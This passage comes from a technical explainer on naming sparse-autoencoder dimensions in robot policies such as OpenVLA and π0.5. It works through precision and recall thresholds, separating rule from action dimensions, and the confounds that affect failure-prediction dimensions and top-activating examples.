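MIND fixes its list of concepts before examining any activations. State concepts describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". In the toy code of six numbers, this distinction lets MIND attribute the gripper's early closing to a premature decision rather than a misjudgement of the bowl's position.

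MIND tries firing levels τ of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, again as fractions of the dimension's maximum activation. A pair made up of a concept and a level is eligible as a name if it meets three conditions:

- precision of at least 0.9
- recall of at least 0.05
- at least 50 firings

The eligible pair with the highest recall becomes the name. In this invented example for one dimension, "gripper closing next" is true on 1,000 frames and "gripper near the bowl" on 3,000.

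| Level τ | Firings | "Closing next": precision | Recall | "Near the bowl": precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 160 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.049 |

Neither concept reaches the precision floor at the two lower levels. Both reach it at 0.2, and at 0.3 "near the bowl" just misses the recall floor. Of the three remaining pairs of concept and level, "closing next" at 0.2 has the highest recall. At that level the dimension fires correctly 279 times for "closing next" and 273 times for "near the bowl", but "closing next" occurs a third as often, so its hits are a larger share of its occurrences.

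The name and level must then pass again on held-out episodes, with the same floors. The firings must also come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one of them. Suppose the dimension fires 120 times across eight held-out episodes, correctly on 111, and the concept occurs 500 times. Precision is 0.93 and recall is 0.22. The name holds if the busiest episode supplies 40 of the firings, but fails if it supplies 70, because one unusual scene could then account for most of the evidence.

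For OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues fit the SAE on even-numbered frames and choose names on odd-numbered ones. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so this split alone would be a weak test. The held-out episodes are a harder test because they start from new initial states and include a task left out when fitting the SAE. In each task suite, 15 to 31 dimensions kept a decision name at new initial states and 13 to 28 kept a state name, while none of the policy's own neurons got either kind of name.

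The thresholds do not account for a concept's base rate. A concept that is true on 95% of frames would reach the minimum precision for almost any dimension, so the thresholds need a control such as shuffled labels, which Ahmed and colleagues include.

The low recall floor also limits what we can infer when a dimension does not fire. Suppose that a concept is true on 3,000 of 10,000 frames, and its dimension fires on 150 of them and on 15 other frames. The name passes, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.05. But on the frames where the dimension does not fire, the concept is still true 29% of the time, close to its base rate of 30%. In MIND's reports, a concept whose dimensions never fire nevertheless counts as one the policy did not represent. That inference is reasonable if the dimensions have high recall, or if several of them cover the concept together, but the naming rule does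 not guarantee either.

### An action and the rule behind it

In the sorting game, "the last move was rejected" would be a state concept and "bucket 1 next" a decision concept. "The policy is following R2" fits neither category well, because it describes how the policy will treat every shape. Tan and colleagues scored eight concepts, none of which is a rule.

A dimension for the action "circle to bucket 1" should fire on one of R2's four moves. A dimension for "following R2" should fire on all four: circle to bucket 1, star to 3, square to 0 and triangle to 2. We can compare their scores on an example set of 800 correct decisions that the policy makes after it has identified the rule, with 100 for each shape under each rule.

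| Concept | Action dimension: precision | Recall | Rule dimension: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Bucket 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Following R2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect rule dimension has a precision of 0.25 for every shape and every bucket. This is below 0.30, the lowest threshold in Tan and colleagues' sweep, so the dimension would not enter any of their groups. Eight action dimensions, one for each move that either rule permits, would give a perfect nAUC for all eight concepts, so the published scores would be the same whether or not the SAE contained a rule dimension.

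Adding "following R2" to the list of concepts would not be enough. The action dimension has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 for that concept, which clears both of MIND's floors. If the list contained no better description, such as "circle to bucket 1", the dimension could receive the rule's name. A group score would fail as well, since the four action dimensions for R2 together have perfect precision and recall. A stricter score would compute recall separately for each shape and keep the lowest value:

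Rule recall = minimum over shapes s of P(zⱼ > 0 | following R2, chosen shape is s)

The action dimension scores 0 and the rule dimension scores 1.

A description made of several conditions would also show the difference. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the board and the latest move. They then turned the branches with high activation into a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions joined by AND. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer, the tree explained more than 70% of the variance in activation.

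To test the descriptions, Singh and colleagues silenced the neurons tied to one pattern of discs that makes a square legal. Outside the centre of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when a different pattern made the same square legal.

A tree fitted to the sorting game could distinguish "circle AND bucket 1" from a list of all four R2 moves. But the tree can only use the inputs it receives, so if those were only shapes and buckets, it could describe a dimension for "following R2" only in terms of the moves that R2 produces.

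### Why an SAE may have no rule dimension

The sparsity penalty can favour action dimensions even if the policy represents the rule separately. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes how an SAE may learn one dimension for "red triangle" instead of one for "red" and one for "triangle". If a policy represents two facts along perpendicular directions of length one, two separate dimensions need a total activation of 2 to rebuild a vector that contains both. A single dimension pointing halfway between them needs √2, or about 1.41, so its penalty is 29% lower.

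The published rollouts from the sorting game suggest that its SAE learned some combined dimensions. When the policy tries a triangle in bucket 2, the highest activation is 3.92 in both the triangle group and the bucket 2 group. The simplest explanation is that one dimension belongs to both groups and responds to that move.

Several specific dimensions can also replace a general one (feature splitting), or the general dimension can remain but stop firing on some examples of its concept (feature absorption). Bussmann and colleagues found a dimension in a small SAE that fired on female names and on words such as "she" and "girl". In a larger SAE, the corresponding dimension stopped firing on "Lily", which had its own dimension. In the sorting game, a rule dimension might fire on R2's stars, squares and triangles but not on its circles. Its precision for the rule would be perfect, but its lowest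 recall by shape would be zero.

The policy may therefore represent the rule even if no dimension matches it. Bussmann and colleagues propose an SAE that keeps general dimensions more often. It contains nested sets of dimensions, and each smaller set has to rebuild the vector without the rest. The smallest set has too few dimensions to have one for every specific case, so it tends to learn general concepts.

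### What Othello models reveal about rules

There are two ways to look for an Othello rule inside a network. The first is to check whether the network distinguishes legal moves from illegal ones. Cao and colleagues tested three kinds of illegal move, which were placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one that encloses no opposing discs, and making a move that only the other player could legally make. They replaced a single move in each randomly generated legal game, so that the legal and illegal versions shared the same history.

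A linear probe on OthelloGPT's vectors separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one, so 0.5 is chance. A second probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was correct 78% of the time and did worst on occupied squares.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the network's vector moves from one turn to the next and compares this distance with those in legal games. Illegal moves tend to produce unusually short steps. The detector's AUROC was 0.68 on the original vectors and about 0.75 on the codes of the best SAE. Because it uses the distance between whole codes, it does not identify a dimension for any rule.

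These experiments concern whether a move fits a rule, but they cannot show whether a network represents which rules are in force, because OthelloGPT learned only one set. To study this, *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained one Transformer on two versions of the game. In ordinary Othello, a move flips every enclosed disc, while in the variant it flips only the two outermost discs in the enclosed line. The same opening can be legal in both versions but lead to different boards.

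Chawla and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to estimate how likely each version was, given the moves so far. They also trained a baseline probe on a list of which move occurred at which turn, because the moves themselves contain clues. Probes on the first four layers did no better than this baseline. Probes on layers 5 to 8 were about 90% accurate, which indicates that the network had computed something about the rules that a linear probe could not read from the move list.

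They then changed the signal on openings that were legal in both versions. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one version, a share of 0.48 initially went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Pushing the network towards ordinary Othello raised this share to 0.68, and pushing it towards the variant lowered it to 0.01. The rule signal could therefore change the network's choice of move even when the move history stayed the same.

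However, one component that contributed to the signal was active for squares where the two versions implied different discs and almost inactive elsewhere, so the signal was not simply a label for the whole game. In the sorting game, R1 and R2 differ on every shape, so a similar signal could appear at every decision and look like a general rule dimension.

### Separating the rule from the action in the sorting game

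In the sorting game, dimensions are harder to interpret when they are scored on the policy's own rollouts. Once the policy has identified the rule, any two of the shape, the bucket and the rule determine the third. A dimension for "circle to bucket 1" and one for "circle, while following R2" would then fire on exactly the same decisions, so they would have the same precision and recall on those rollouts.

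One check that needs no new rollouts is to look at the first marker in each decision, before the policy has picked an object. A rule dimension should already be active there, whichever shape comes next. An action dimension might also be active if the policy plans the whole move in advance, but only before the move it matches. *Neural correlates of rules and conflict in medial prefrontal cortex* reports a comparable result in neuroscience. Averaged over response direction, the activity of 79 rule-selective neurons differed between two rules even before the cues appeared.

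Another check is to train a rule classifier on some shapes and test it on others. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* did this with two sets of coloured stimuli. After learning, a classifier trained to read the context from neural activity recorded with one set also worked on the other.

In the sorting game, a researcher could train a classifier on circles and stars and test it on squares and triangles. This split is especially demanding because bucket 0 would occur only under R1 and bucket 3 only under R2 in training. In testing, both associations are reversed, and bucket 2 is new. A classifier that had learned buckets instead of rules would therefore get many test decisions wrong.

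The policy's habits create a further problem. If it always opens with R2, it switches to R1 only after a rejection. A dimension that seems to mean "following R1" might then mean only "the game has rejected a move". To separate the two, a researcher can write the opening move into the policy's input instead of letting the policy choose it:

| Forced opening | Verdict | Rule in force | Rejection in the history |
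|---|---|---|---|
| Circle to bucket 1 | Accepted | R2 | No |
| Circle to bucket 1 | Rejected | R1 | Yes |
| Circle to bucket 0 | Accepted | R1 | No |
| Circle to bucket 0 | Rejected | R2 | Yes |

A policy that always opens with R2 produces only histories like the first two. If the researcher uses all four, a dimension for R1 should fire after the second and third, and a dimension for rejection should fire after the second and fourth. The next object could be a star, so the policy has to apply the rule to a shape it has not yet tried. The researcher would also have to check that the policy puts the star in the right bucket, since the policy may rarely have seen histories that open with R1.

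Cao and colleagues' altered games show how to control such comparisons. They copied each game into as many as nine versions that differed only in one move, with even the later moves kept the same. In the sorting game, an accepted object leaves the board and a rejected one stays, so changing that move also changes the board. The researcher could start the accepted version with an extra circle so that the policy gets the same current board in both versions.

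Forced histories still cannot separate "circle to bucket 1" from "circle, while following R2", because R1 never permits a circle in bucket 1. Separating them requires another rule that does, such as an R3 that sends circles to bucket 1, stars to 2, squares to 3 and triangles to 0. R3 would agree with R2 on circles and with neither R1 nor R2 on any other shape. Pulick and colleagues designed the Game of Hidden Rules for small, controlled changes of this kind.

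An action dimension should then fire on circles under both R2 and R3, while a dimension tied to R2 should fire on them only under R2. The comparison has to use circles chosen after the policy has placed another shape, because an accepted circle in bucket 1 would no longer show which rule applies.

Animal experiments use the same logic to separate what an animal perceives from what it does. In *Robust encoding of stimulus–response mapping by neurons in visual cortex*, Jonikaitis, Xia and Moore (2025) trained monkeys on two tasks that linked a remembered cue to different eye movements. During the delay, neurons in one visual area signalled the required movement rather than the location of the cue. R1 and R2 already allow this comparison for shapes and buckets, since they send the same shape to different places. R3 would also allow a comparison of one action under two rules, but the policy would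 have to learn R3 through further training, and the researcher would then need to fit a new SAE and find the dimension again.

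## What the success rate of the strongest decisions shows

A perfect match between a dimension and an action doesn't show whether the action tends to work. To measure that, researchers label each of the dimension's strongest examples with its outcome and calculate the share that succeeded. In the sorting game, every decision has its own outcome, because the game accepts or rejects each move. Robot benchmarks usually record one outcome for a whole rollout, so every moment of a failed rollout counts as a failure, even those before anything went wrong.

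This success rate is the precision for the concept "success", so it should be compared with a base rate. An overall base rate can be misleading, because the chance of success changes within a rollout and between tasks.

### Why the sorting game's profiles are half correct and always correct

Suppose a policy probes and switches perfectly, always opens with an R2 move, and plays 1,000 episodes, half under each rule. Under R2, the game accepts all nine of the policy's moves. Under R1, it rejects the first move and accepts the next nine.

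| Moves | Number | Accepted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move of an episode | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| Later moves, no rejection so far | 4,000 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Moves after a rejection | 4,500 | 4,500 | 100% |
| All moves | 9,500 | 9,000 | 94.7% |

Both of Tan and colleagues' profiles look informative when compared with the overall success rate of 94.7%. At that rate, about 61 of 64 random moves would succeed. Only about half of the 64 circle moves did, which would suggest that the circle dimension represents a mistake. All 64 of dimension 8720's square moves succeeded, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so this dimension would seem to represent success.

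The timing of the moves explains both results. The circle moves come at the start of an episode, when any move that fits one of the two rules has an even chance of being right. The square moves come after a rejection, when this policy's moves are always right. Neither success rate differs from the base rate for its row, so neither is evidence that the dimension encodes correctness.

No dimension could predict whether these opening moves succeed, because the policy has no information about the rule yet. After the first move, a perfect policy makes no mistakes. A researcher could therefore find a dimension for correctness only from the errors of an imperfect policy, such as putting a star in the wrong bucket after earlier moves have revealed the rule. The researcher would need to compare accepted and rejected moves that share the same step number, earlier feedback and shape.

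Even then, the dimension could at most represent an expectation of success. Suppose the policy has identified R1 and is about to send a square to bucket 2 when the researcher secretly changes the rule to R2. The game now rejects the move, but dimension 8720 has the same activation as it would have had without the change, because the policy's input is the same.

### Success among OpenVLA's strongest rollouts

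Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, looked for dimensions associated with success and failure in OpenVLA. They ran the policy on LIBERO-10, a suite of ten longer tasks, from 50 starting states per task. Of the 500 rollouts, 258 succeeded (51.6%), and the others ran until the limit of 520 steps. They recorded vectors from the policy's first layer, averaged over the image, and fitted an SAE with 2,048 dimensions. This SAE keeps the 64 highest activations at each step and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising activation.

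To rank the rollouts for a dimension, they averaged its activation over the previous 40 steps and took the highest value that this average reached in each rollout. They then calculated the success rate among the top 30 rollouts. These are the five dimensions with the lowest rates and the five with the highest:

| Dimension | Successes among the top 30 | Number of tasks they come from |
|---|---|---|
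| 480 | 1 | 4 |
| 850 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 | 1 | 1 |
| 467 | 1 | 1 |
| 685 | 2 | 5 |
| 1578 | 28 | 3 |
| 748 | 27 | 1 |
| 132 | 27 | 1 |
| 1671 | 26 | 2 |
| 1528 | 26 | 1 |

Thirty rollouts drawn at random from all 500 would include about 15 successes. Fewer than one in a hundred million such draws would include one success or none, so chance would not explain the result for dimension 480, even if it were picked as the most extreme of 2,048 dimensions. But this comparison assumes that the top 30 rollouts are drawn evenly from all ten tasks.

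### Comparing a dimension with its own tasks

OpenVLA succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts at putting a book in a caddy, but in only 6 of 50 at putting two moka pots on a stove. A dimension that responds to moka pots could therefore have mostly failures in its top 30 without representing anything about failure.

Dimensions 850, 35 and 467 each take all 30 of their strongest rollouts from the moka-pot task. Rogers and colleagues do not compare them with that task's base rate, but we can do so from the published figures. A random 30 of the task's 50 rollouts would include 3.6 successes on average. It includes at most one if at least five of the six successes fall among the 20 rollouts left out:

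P(at most 1 success) = [C(20, 6) + 30 · C(20, 5)] / C(50, 6) = 503,880 / 15,890,700 ≈ 0.032

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts from n. A probability of 3% would be modest evidence for one dimension chosen in advance, but these three dimensions are among the most extreme of 2,048. If 95 dimensions had all of their top 30 rollouts in this task, we would expect about three to have at most one success by chance. The three are also not independent evidence, because any two sets of 30 from the same 50 rollouts share at least ten.

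The same problem affects dimensions 748 and 132, whose top 30 decisions come from the book task. Thirty random decisions from that task would include 24 successes on average, and would include 27 or more about 4% of the time.

Dimension 480 is harder to explain in this way, because its 29 failures span four tasks. One of these is turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it, where OpenVLA succeeds 62% of the time. For a dimension that draws on several tasks, the expected number of successes is:

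Expected successes = Σ (rollouts from the task × the task's success rate)

For example, suppose that 18 of its top 30 came from the task with two moka pots, five from a task with a 36% success rate, five from the task with a 62% rate, and two from a task with a 50% rate. The expected number of successes would be about eight. A random set of 30 rollouts with this mix would have at most one success about once in 7,000 draws. Chance would then be an unlikely but possible explanation, even among 2,048 dimensions. The real split could make the evidence stronger or weaker.

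The 28 successes for dimension 1578 come from three tasks. No task has a success rate above 80%, so any mix of tasks would average at most 24 successes. The dimension's success rate is therefore higher than we would expect from the tasks alone, although it too was selected as an extreme case.

### Longer rollouts and later stages

Comparing rollouts within a task still doesn't correct for their length. Failed rollouts last 520 steps, while successful ones stop as soon as the robot finishes, so a dimension has more steps in which to reach a high peak during a failure. Suppose that successful rollouts last 260 steps on average and a dimension peaks at random moments. Failures would supply 65% of the steps, although they make up 48% of the rollouts. About 20 of the dimension's top 30 would then be failures, even though its activation is unrelated to the outcome.

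Averaging over 40 steps also favours states that last. For example, a dimension might have an activation of 1 whenever the gripper is near a pot and 0 otherwise. In a successful rollout, the gripper might be there for 15 steps before lifting the pot, which gives a peak average of 15/40, or 0.375. If the robot gets stuck there for at least 40 steps, the average reaches 1. Stuck rollouts would therefore fill the top of the list, even though the dimension responds the same way to good and bad approaches.

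This may partly explain dimension 480. Rogers and colleagues found that its activation rises sharply in the failed moka-pot rollouts and then stays high while the robot remains almost still near the pot.

Other studies show how much rollout length can inflate a failure score. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to detect failures of OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of OpenVLA. Successful rollouts had a median of 13 replanning steps (points where the policy computes a new sequence of actions), and failed ones had a median of 28. The number of steps alone separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

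One detector measures how much the chosen action varies under small disturbances to the policy's internal vectors. It scored 1.000 over whole rollouts but only 0.539 over the first five replanning steps, close to the chance level of 0.5. With only 14 failures in 500 rollouts, this result does not rule out a weak early signal.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop for a monitor that measures the time since the robot's hand last moved noticeably. Its AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637 with only an early part of each rollout.

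The simplest correction is to compare peaks over an early period that every rollout completes. To include later behaviour, Li and colleagues compare only the rollouts still running at a given step, so all of them have run for the same number of steps. But the successful rollouts still running at a late step are unusually slow, so the result does not describe successes in general.

Timing also complicates the link between the success-associated dimensions and success. Dimension 1578 is highly active when the robot carries a grasped object to a basket, and dimension 132 when it places the book in the caddy. By then, the robot has already avoided the earlier ways to fail, so the right comparison is with other rollouts that reached the same stage. Later moves in the sorting game likewise need a different base rate from the first.

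### Predicting failure before the point of no return

Rogers and colleagues also tested whether all the dimensions together can predict failure. They trained classifiers on 324 rollouts, using either the SAE's activations or the original vectors, again averaged over 40 steps. On 95 held-out rollouts, the AUROC over all steps was 0.81 for the SAE and 0.80 for the original vectors. Rollout length may explain some of this performance, since nearly all the rollouts still running at late steps are failures. But the AUROC was already 0.68 in the first 80 steps, when length could not have helped much.

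A prediction is useful only if the robot can still succeed. To estimate when it no longer can, Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states from the 51 failed held-out rollouts and let the policy continue from each state four times. These continuations used random sampling, because the policy's usual choice of the most probable action would have repeated the original failure. The point of no return is the earliest tested state from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 0.1. With four continuations per state, this means that none succeeds from that state or any later one tested.

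The estimate is coarse because each state has only four continuations. If a state's true success rate is 25%, all four will fail 32% of the time. Continuations can also fail because time runs out before the robot recovers. With fewer than 100 steps left, 0.2% of continuations succeeded, compared with 18–23% when 200 steps were left. Rogers and colleagues therefore excluded points of no return after step 420 from their main test.

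Researchers who label failures by hand face a similar ambiguity. *SAFE* (2025), an earlier study of failure detection in robot policies, describes rollouts that looked plausible throughout and failed only because they ran out of time. The annotators marked these as failing at the end.

The point of no return also depends on what the robot is allowed to do next. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored states from 66 failed rollouts of OpenVLA-OFT and counted a state as recoverable if its estimated chance of success was at least 50%. When the policy continued as before, 14 of the failures contained a recoverable state. When the robot could also use a fixed recovery routine, such as releasing the object and moving its arm back, 34 did.

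Rogers and colleagues took 25 failures with a usable point of no return and compared the steps before that point with steps at matching times in successful rollouts. The SAE classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79), compared with 0.65 (0.57 to 0.74) for the original vectors. The intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

Matching the times removes the effect of length but not the differences between tasks. A classifier could recognise the task from the image and predict failure at that task's usual rate, without using anything about how the attempt is going. Calculated from the success rates of the ten tasks, its AUROC over the 500 rollouts would be 0.70, about the same as the SAE classifier's result before the point of no return.

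The comparison is approximate, because the 25 failures may come from a different mix of tasks. Even so, it means that 0.71 is not enough to show that the policy's vectors distinguish a bad attempt from a good one at the same task. The predicted probability of failure also rises as recoverability falls, which task identity cannot explain. But the base rate of failure rises with time too, because successful rollouts keep dropping out. Comparing failures and successes within each task, at the same step, would separate these explanations.

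### False alarms when failures are rare

To turn a prediction into an alarm, researchers choose a threshold. Rogers and colleagues raise an alarm when the predicted probability of failure reaches the threshold twice in a row:

| Threshold | Successful rollouts with an alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median warning time for those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
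| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

About half of the rollouts in this study failed. As a policy became more reliable, false alarms would quickly outnumber useful warnings. If 50 of 1,000 rollouts failed and the warning rates for failed and successful rollouts stayed the same, the strictest threshold would give 16 or 17 useful warnings and 133 false alarms.

AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common failures are. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise the last steps before a failure when a black rectangle covered part of the camera image. Its AUROC was 0.972, but its AUPRC, which summarises precision across levels of recall, was only 0.352.

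For random scores, AUPRC equals the base rate. In a rollout of 500 steps, a warning period of 16 steps would make up about 3%, so an AUPRC of 0.352 would be well above chance but still mean many false positives. On normal images, the same classifier averaged 3.32 warnings per rollout. Mahato and Ren point out that they trained and tested it on the same tasks and starting states, so its high AUROC shows that it can separate these steps in retrospect but doesn't show that it can predict new failures.

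Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable depends on what happens after the alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues considered a robot that stops and starts over. In their two main tests, 11% and 14% of rollouts failed, and a reset took ten times as long as a typical successful rollout. Even a detector that caught every failure immediately would save time only if it interrupted at most about 2–3% of successful rollouts.

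### Markers of failure and causes of failure

A dimension can predict failure without contributing to it. If a robot misses its grasp and then stops moving, a dimension that responds to the motionless arm will be associated with failure, although the missed grasp came first. Rogers and colleagues conclude that their dimensions are better understood as markers of outcomes than as causes.

Their descriptions of the dimensions support this view. They used a vision-language model to describe what the robot was doing when a dimension's activation rose, and later tested the descriptions on unseen clips. Of 12 pairs of a dimension and a task, the model classified nine as ordinary progress, one as unclear and two as early signs of failure. Both signs of failure came from dimension 480 in tasks with moka pots. In a third task, the same dimension responds to a mug held near an open microwave, which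 the model classified as ordinary progress.

In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that dimensions chosen by outcome can still be useful for changing a policy. They studied failures in which the robot acts as though it has grasped an object when it has not. For each dimension, they compared the average peak activation in these failures with the averages in other failures and in successes. Including other failures helps control for length, because failed attempts tend to run long whatever the cause.

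They selected five pairs of a dimension and an image region associated with the mistaken grasps, and five associated with success. They then retrained the policy to make the first group less active and the second more active. OpenVLA's success rate rose from 26% to 58% on a version of LIBERO with altered lighting and backgrounds, and π0.5's rose from 41.9% to 54.3% on a set of simulated kitchen tasks.

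The choice of dimensions seems to have mattered. Choosing the dimensions to suppress with a simpler score reduced the share of rollouts that succeeded without a mistaken grasp from 52.2% to 47.7%, averaged over the two policies. But Lee and colleagues did not repeat the retraining with randomly chosen dimensions. Retraining can also change other parts of the policy's behaviour, so the improvement does not prove that the original activations caused the failures.

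### MIND's failure alarm

In MIND, Ahmed and colleagues instead start from the named dimensions, whose names do not depend on outcomes. They look for combinations of these dimensions that indicate failure, such as a decision to close the gripper too early, so no single dimension has to represent failure.

For each named dimension, the alarm uses five numbers: whether the dimension is active now, the share of time it was active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has recently switched on or off. A logistic model combines these numbers into one score, and the alarm goes off when the score stays above a threshold for three frames. The threshold allows false alarms on 5% of the successful rollouts used for fitting.

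To train the model, Ahmed and colleagues need to know when each failure began. They use the last time the robot dropped the object or the time by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached a stage that the failed one never reached, whichever is earlier. They leave earlier frames out of training because the policy may still have been behaving normally.

| Policy and tasks | AUROC with named dimensions | AUROC with original vectors |
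|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Spatial | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Object | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO Goal | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| π0.5 on a real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The named dimensions detect failures about as well as the original vectors. For π0.5 in simulation, they caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successes, compared with 95% and 6% for the original vectors. The scores are lower for LingBot-VLA, another robot policy, partly because Ahmed and colleagues used only the opening frames so that an attempt's length wouldn't reveal its outcome. Most failures to lift the pot happened after those frames. On the real robot, an operator stopped each failed attempt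 about two seconds after it went wrong, which left little evidence of the failure.

In the LIBERO tests, MIND's alarm depended on more than elapsed time. Its median delay after a failure began was 10 to 28 steps, while a rule that raised an alarm whenever a rollout lasted longer than 95% of successful ones took 49 to 158 steps, depending on the tasks. MIND therefore usually detects a failure already under way, whereas Rogers and colleagues try to predict one while the policy can still recover.

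### Detecting a failure without identifying its type

MIND is also meant to explain each alarm. Because the score is a weighted sum, Ahmed and colleagues can calculate each concept's contribution. In one OpenVLA failure, the decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence, and no dimension for "bowl grasped" was ever active. A language model turns this record into a short note and assigns the failure to a category.

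The notes mostly agree with the record: 85–89% of the model's answers about grasping, holding, placing and movement matched it on OpenVLA. The categories were much less accurate when compared with what happened in the simulator:

| LIBERO suite | Failures | Correct category from the language model | Correct category from a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Object | 14 | 9 | 9 |
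| Goal | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 48 | 15 | 16 |

The fixed rule uses the same record without a language model and does about equally well, so better writing or reasoning over the record may not help much. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to missing concepts, since the record does not cover all the stages that distinguish one type of failure from another. It would also help to know how common each type is, because if one type accounted for more than a third of the failures, always guessing that type would be right more often than the notes are.

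## Why a few top-activating examples mislead

Readers of a top-k profile usually see only a few of its decisions, such as the four boards shown with each profile from the sorting game. Four boards can easily match by chance. A longer list makes a chance match unlikely, but it leaves other problems. The strongest decisions may still differ from the weaker ones, reflect a peculiar dataset, come from only a few rollouts, or result from deliberate changes to the network.

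### Matches that arise by chance

Suppose that a dimension responds to nothing in particular, so its four strongest decisions are effectively a random draw. If the policy picks the four shapes equally often, the probability that all four boards show the same shape is:

4 × (1/4)⁴ = 1/64

The SAE in the sorting game has at least 8,720 dimensions, because one of them is number 8720. Even if none of them responded to anything, about 136 would show the same shape on all four top-activating boards by chance, assuming the shapes are equally common. If the four colours are also equally common, about 270 would match on shape or colour. The two rules permit eight moves between them, and if these are equally common, about 17 dimensions would show the same move on all four boards.

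People also find patterns in random examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated part of a language model and others were random, but the annotators didn't know which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets, and they disagreed about another 11. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 in 25.

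With 64 examples, chance no longer plausibly explains a perfect match. The probability that 64 random decisions all show the same shape is about 10⁻³⁸. Even if we required only half of the 64 to share a shape, we would expect fewer than one of the 8,720 dimensions to meet that threshold by chance.

We can also ask how common the shape must be among decisions like those on the list. If its true share is p, then k independent examples all match with probability pᵏ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a lower 95% confidence limit of 0.05^(1/k):

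| Matching examples | Lower limit on the true share |
|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 64 of 64 | 95% |

Four circles out of four therefore support only the claim that more than 47% of such decisions are circles. These limits also assume that the decisions are independent. If the 64 decisions came from eight rollouts, with eight near-copies of one moment from each, they would count as only eight examples, and the limit would fall to 69%. The policy can make only one opening move per episode, so 64 opening circle moves must come from 64 different episodes, but dimension 8720's square moves could include several from the same episode.

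A longer list gives a better estimate for decisions that activate the dimension as strongly as those on the list and come from the same recordings, but it provides no evidence about other decisions.

### When weaker firings have a different meaning

This invented dimension fires on 2,000 decisions. A quarter of all the policy's choices are circles.

| Activation | Decisions | Circles | Share of circles |
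|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
| 2 to 3 | 236 | 212 | 90% |
| 1 to 2 | 700 | 420 | 60% |
| 0 to 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| All firings | 2,000 | 996 | 50% |

A top-64 profile would show only circles, yet half of the dimension's firings are on other shapes. The weaker firings can matter to the policy because there are many of them. If the average activations in the four bands are 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the top 64 decisions account for less than 10% of the dimension's total activation.

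This is why Ahmed and colleagues make the firing level part of a name in MIND. In the table, the name "circle" has a precision of 92% for activations above 2, but it leaves 1,700 of the 2,000 firings unexplained.

Weak firings can also be related to the strong ones and show that a name is too narrow. Swann and colleagues report that dimension 586 of π0.5 fires when the robot pinches something thin, such as the edge of a plate or a towel. For wider objects, such as cans and blocks, it fires at about half the strength. The strongest examples suggest the name "pinch grasp", but the full range suggests that it tracks how far the gripper is open. Dimension 322 fires most strongly when the robot grasps chess pieces in one office. It also fires, more weakly, on chess boards in unrelated scenes, so a researcher who saw only the strongest examples might conclude that it represents the office.

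### When the meaning depends on the dataset

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that even a strong and consistent pattern among top-activating examples can disappear when the dataset changes. They studied BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and treated each coordinate as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT. The sentences came from four collections, which were Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For a given neuron, they then compared the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most.

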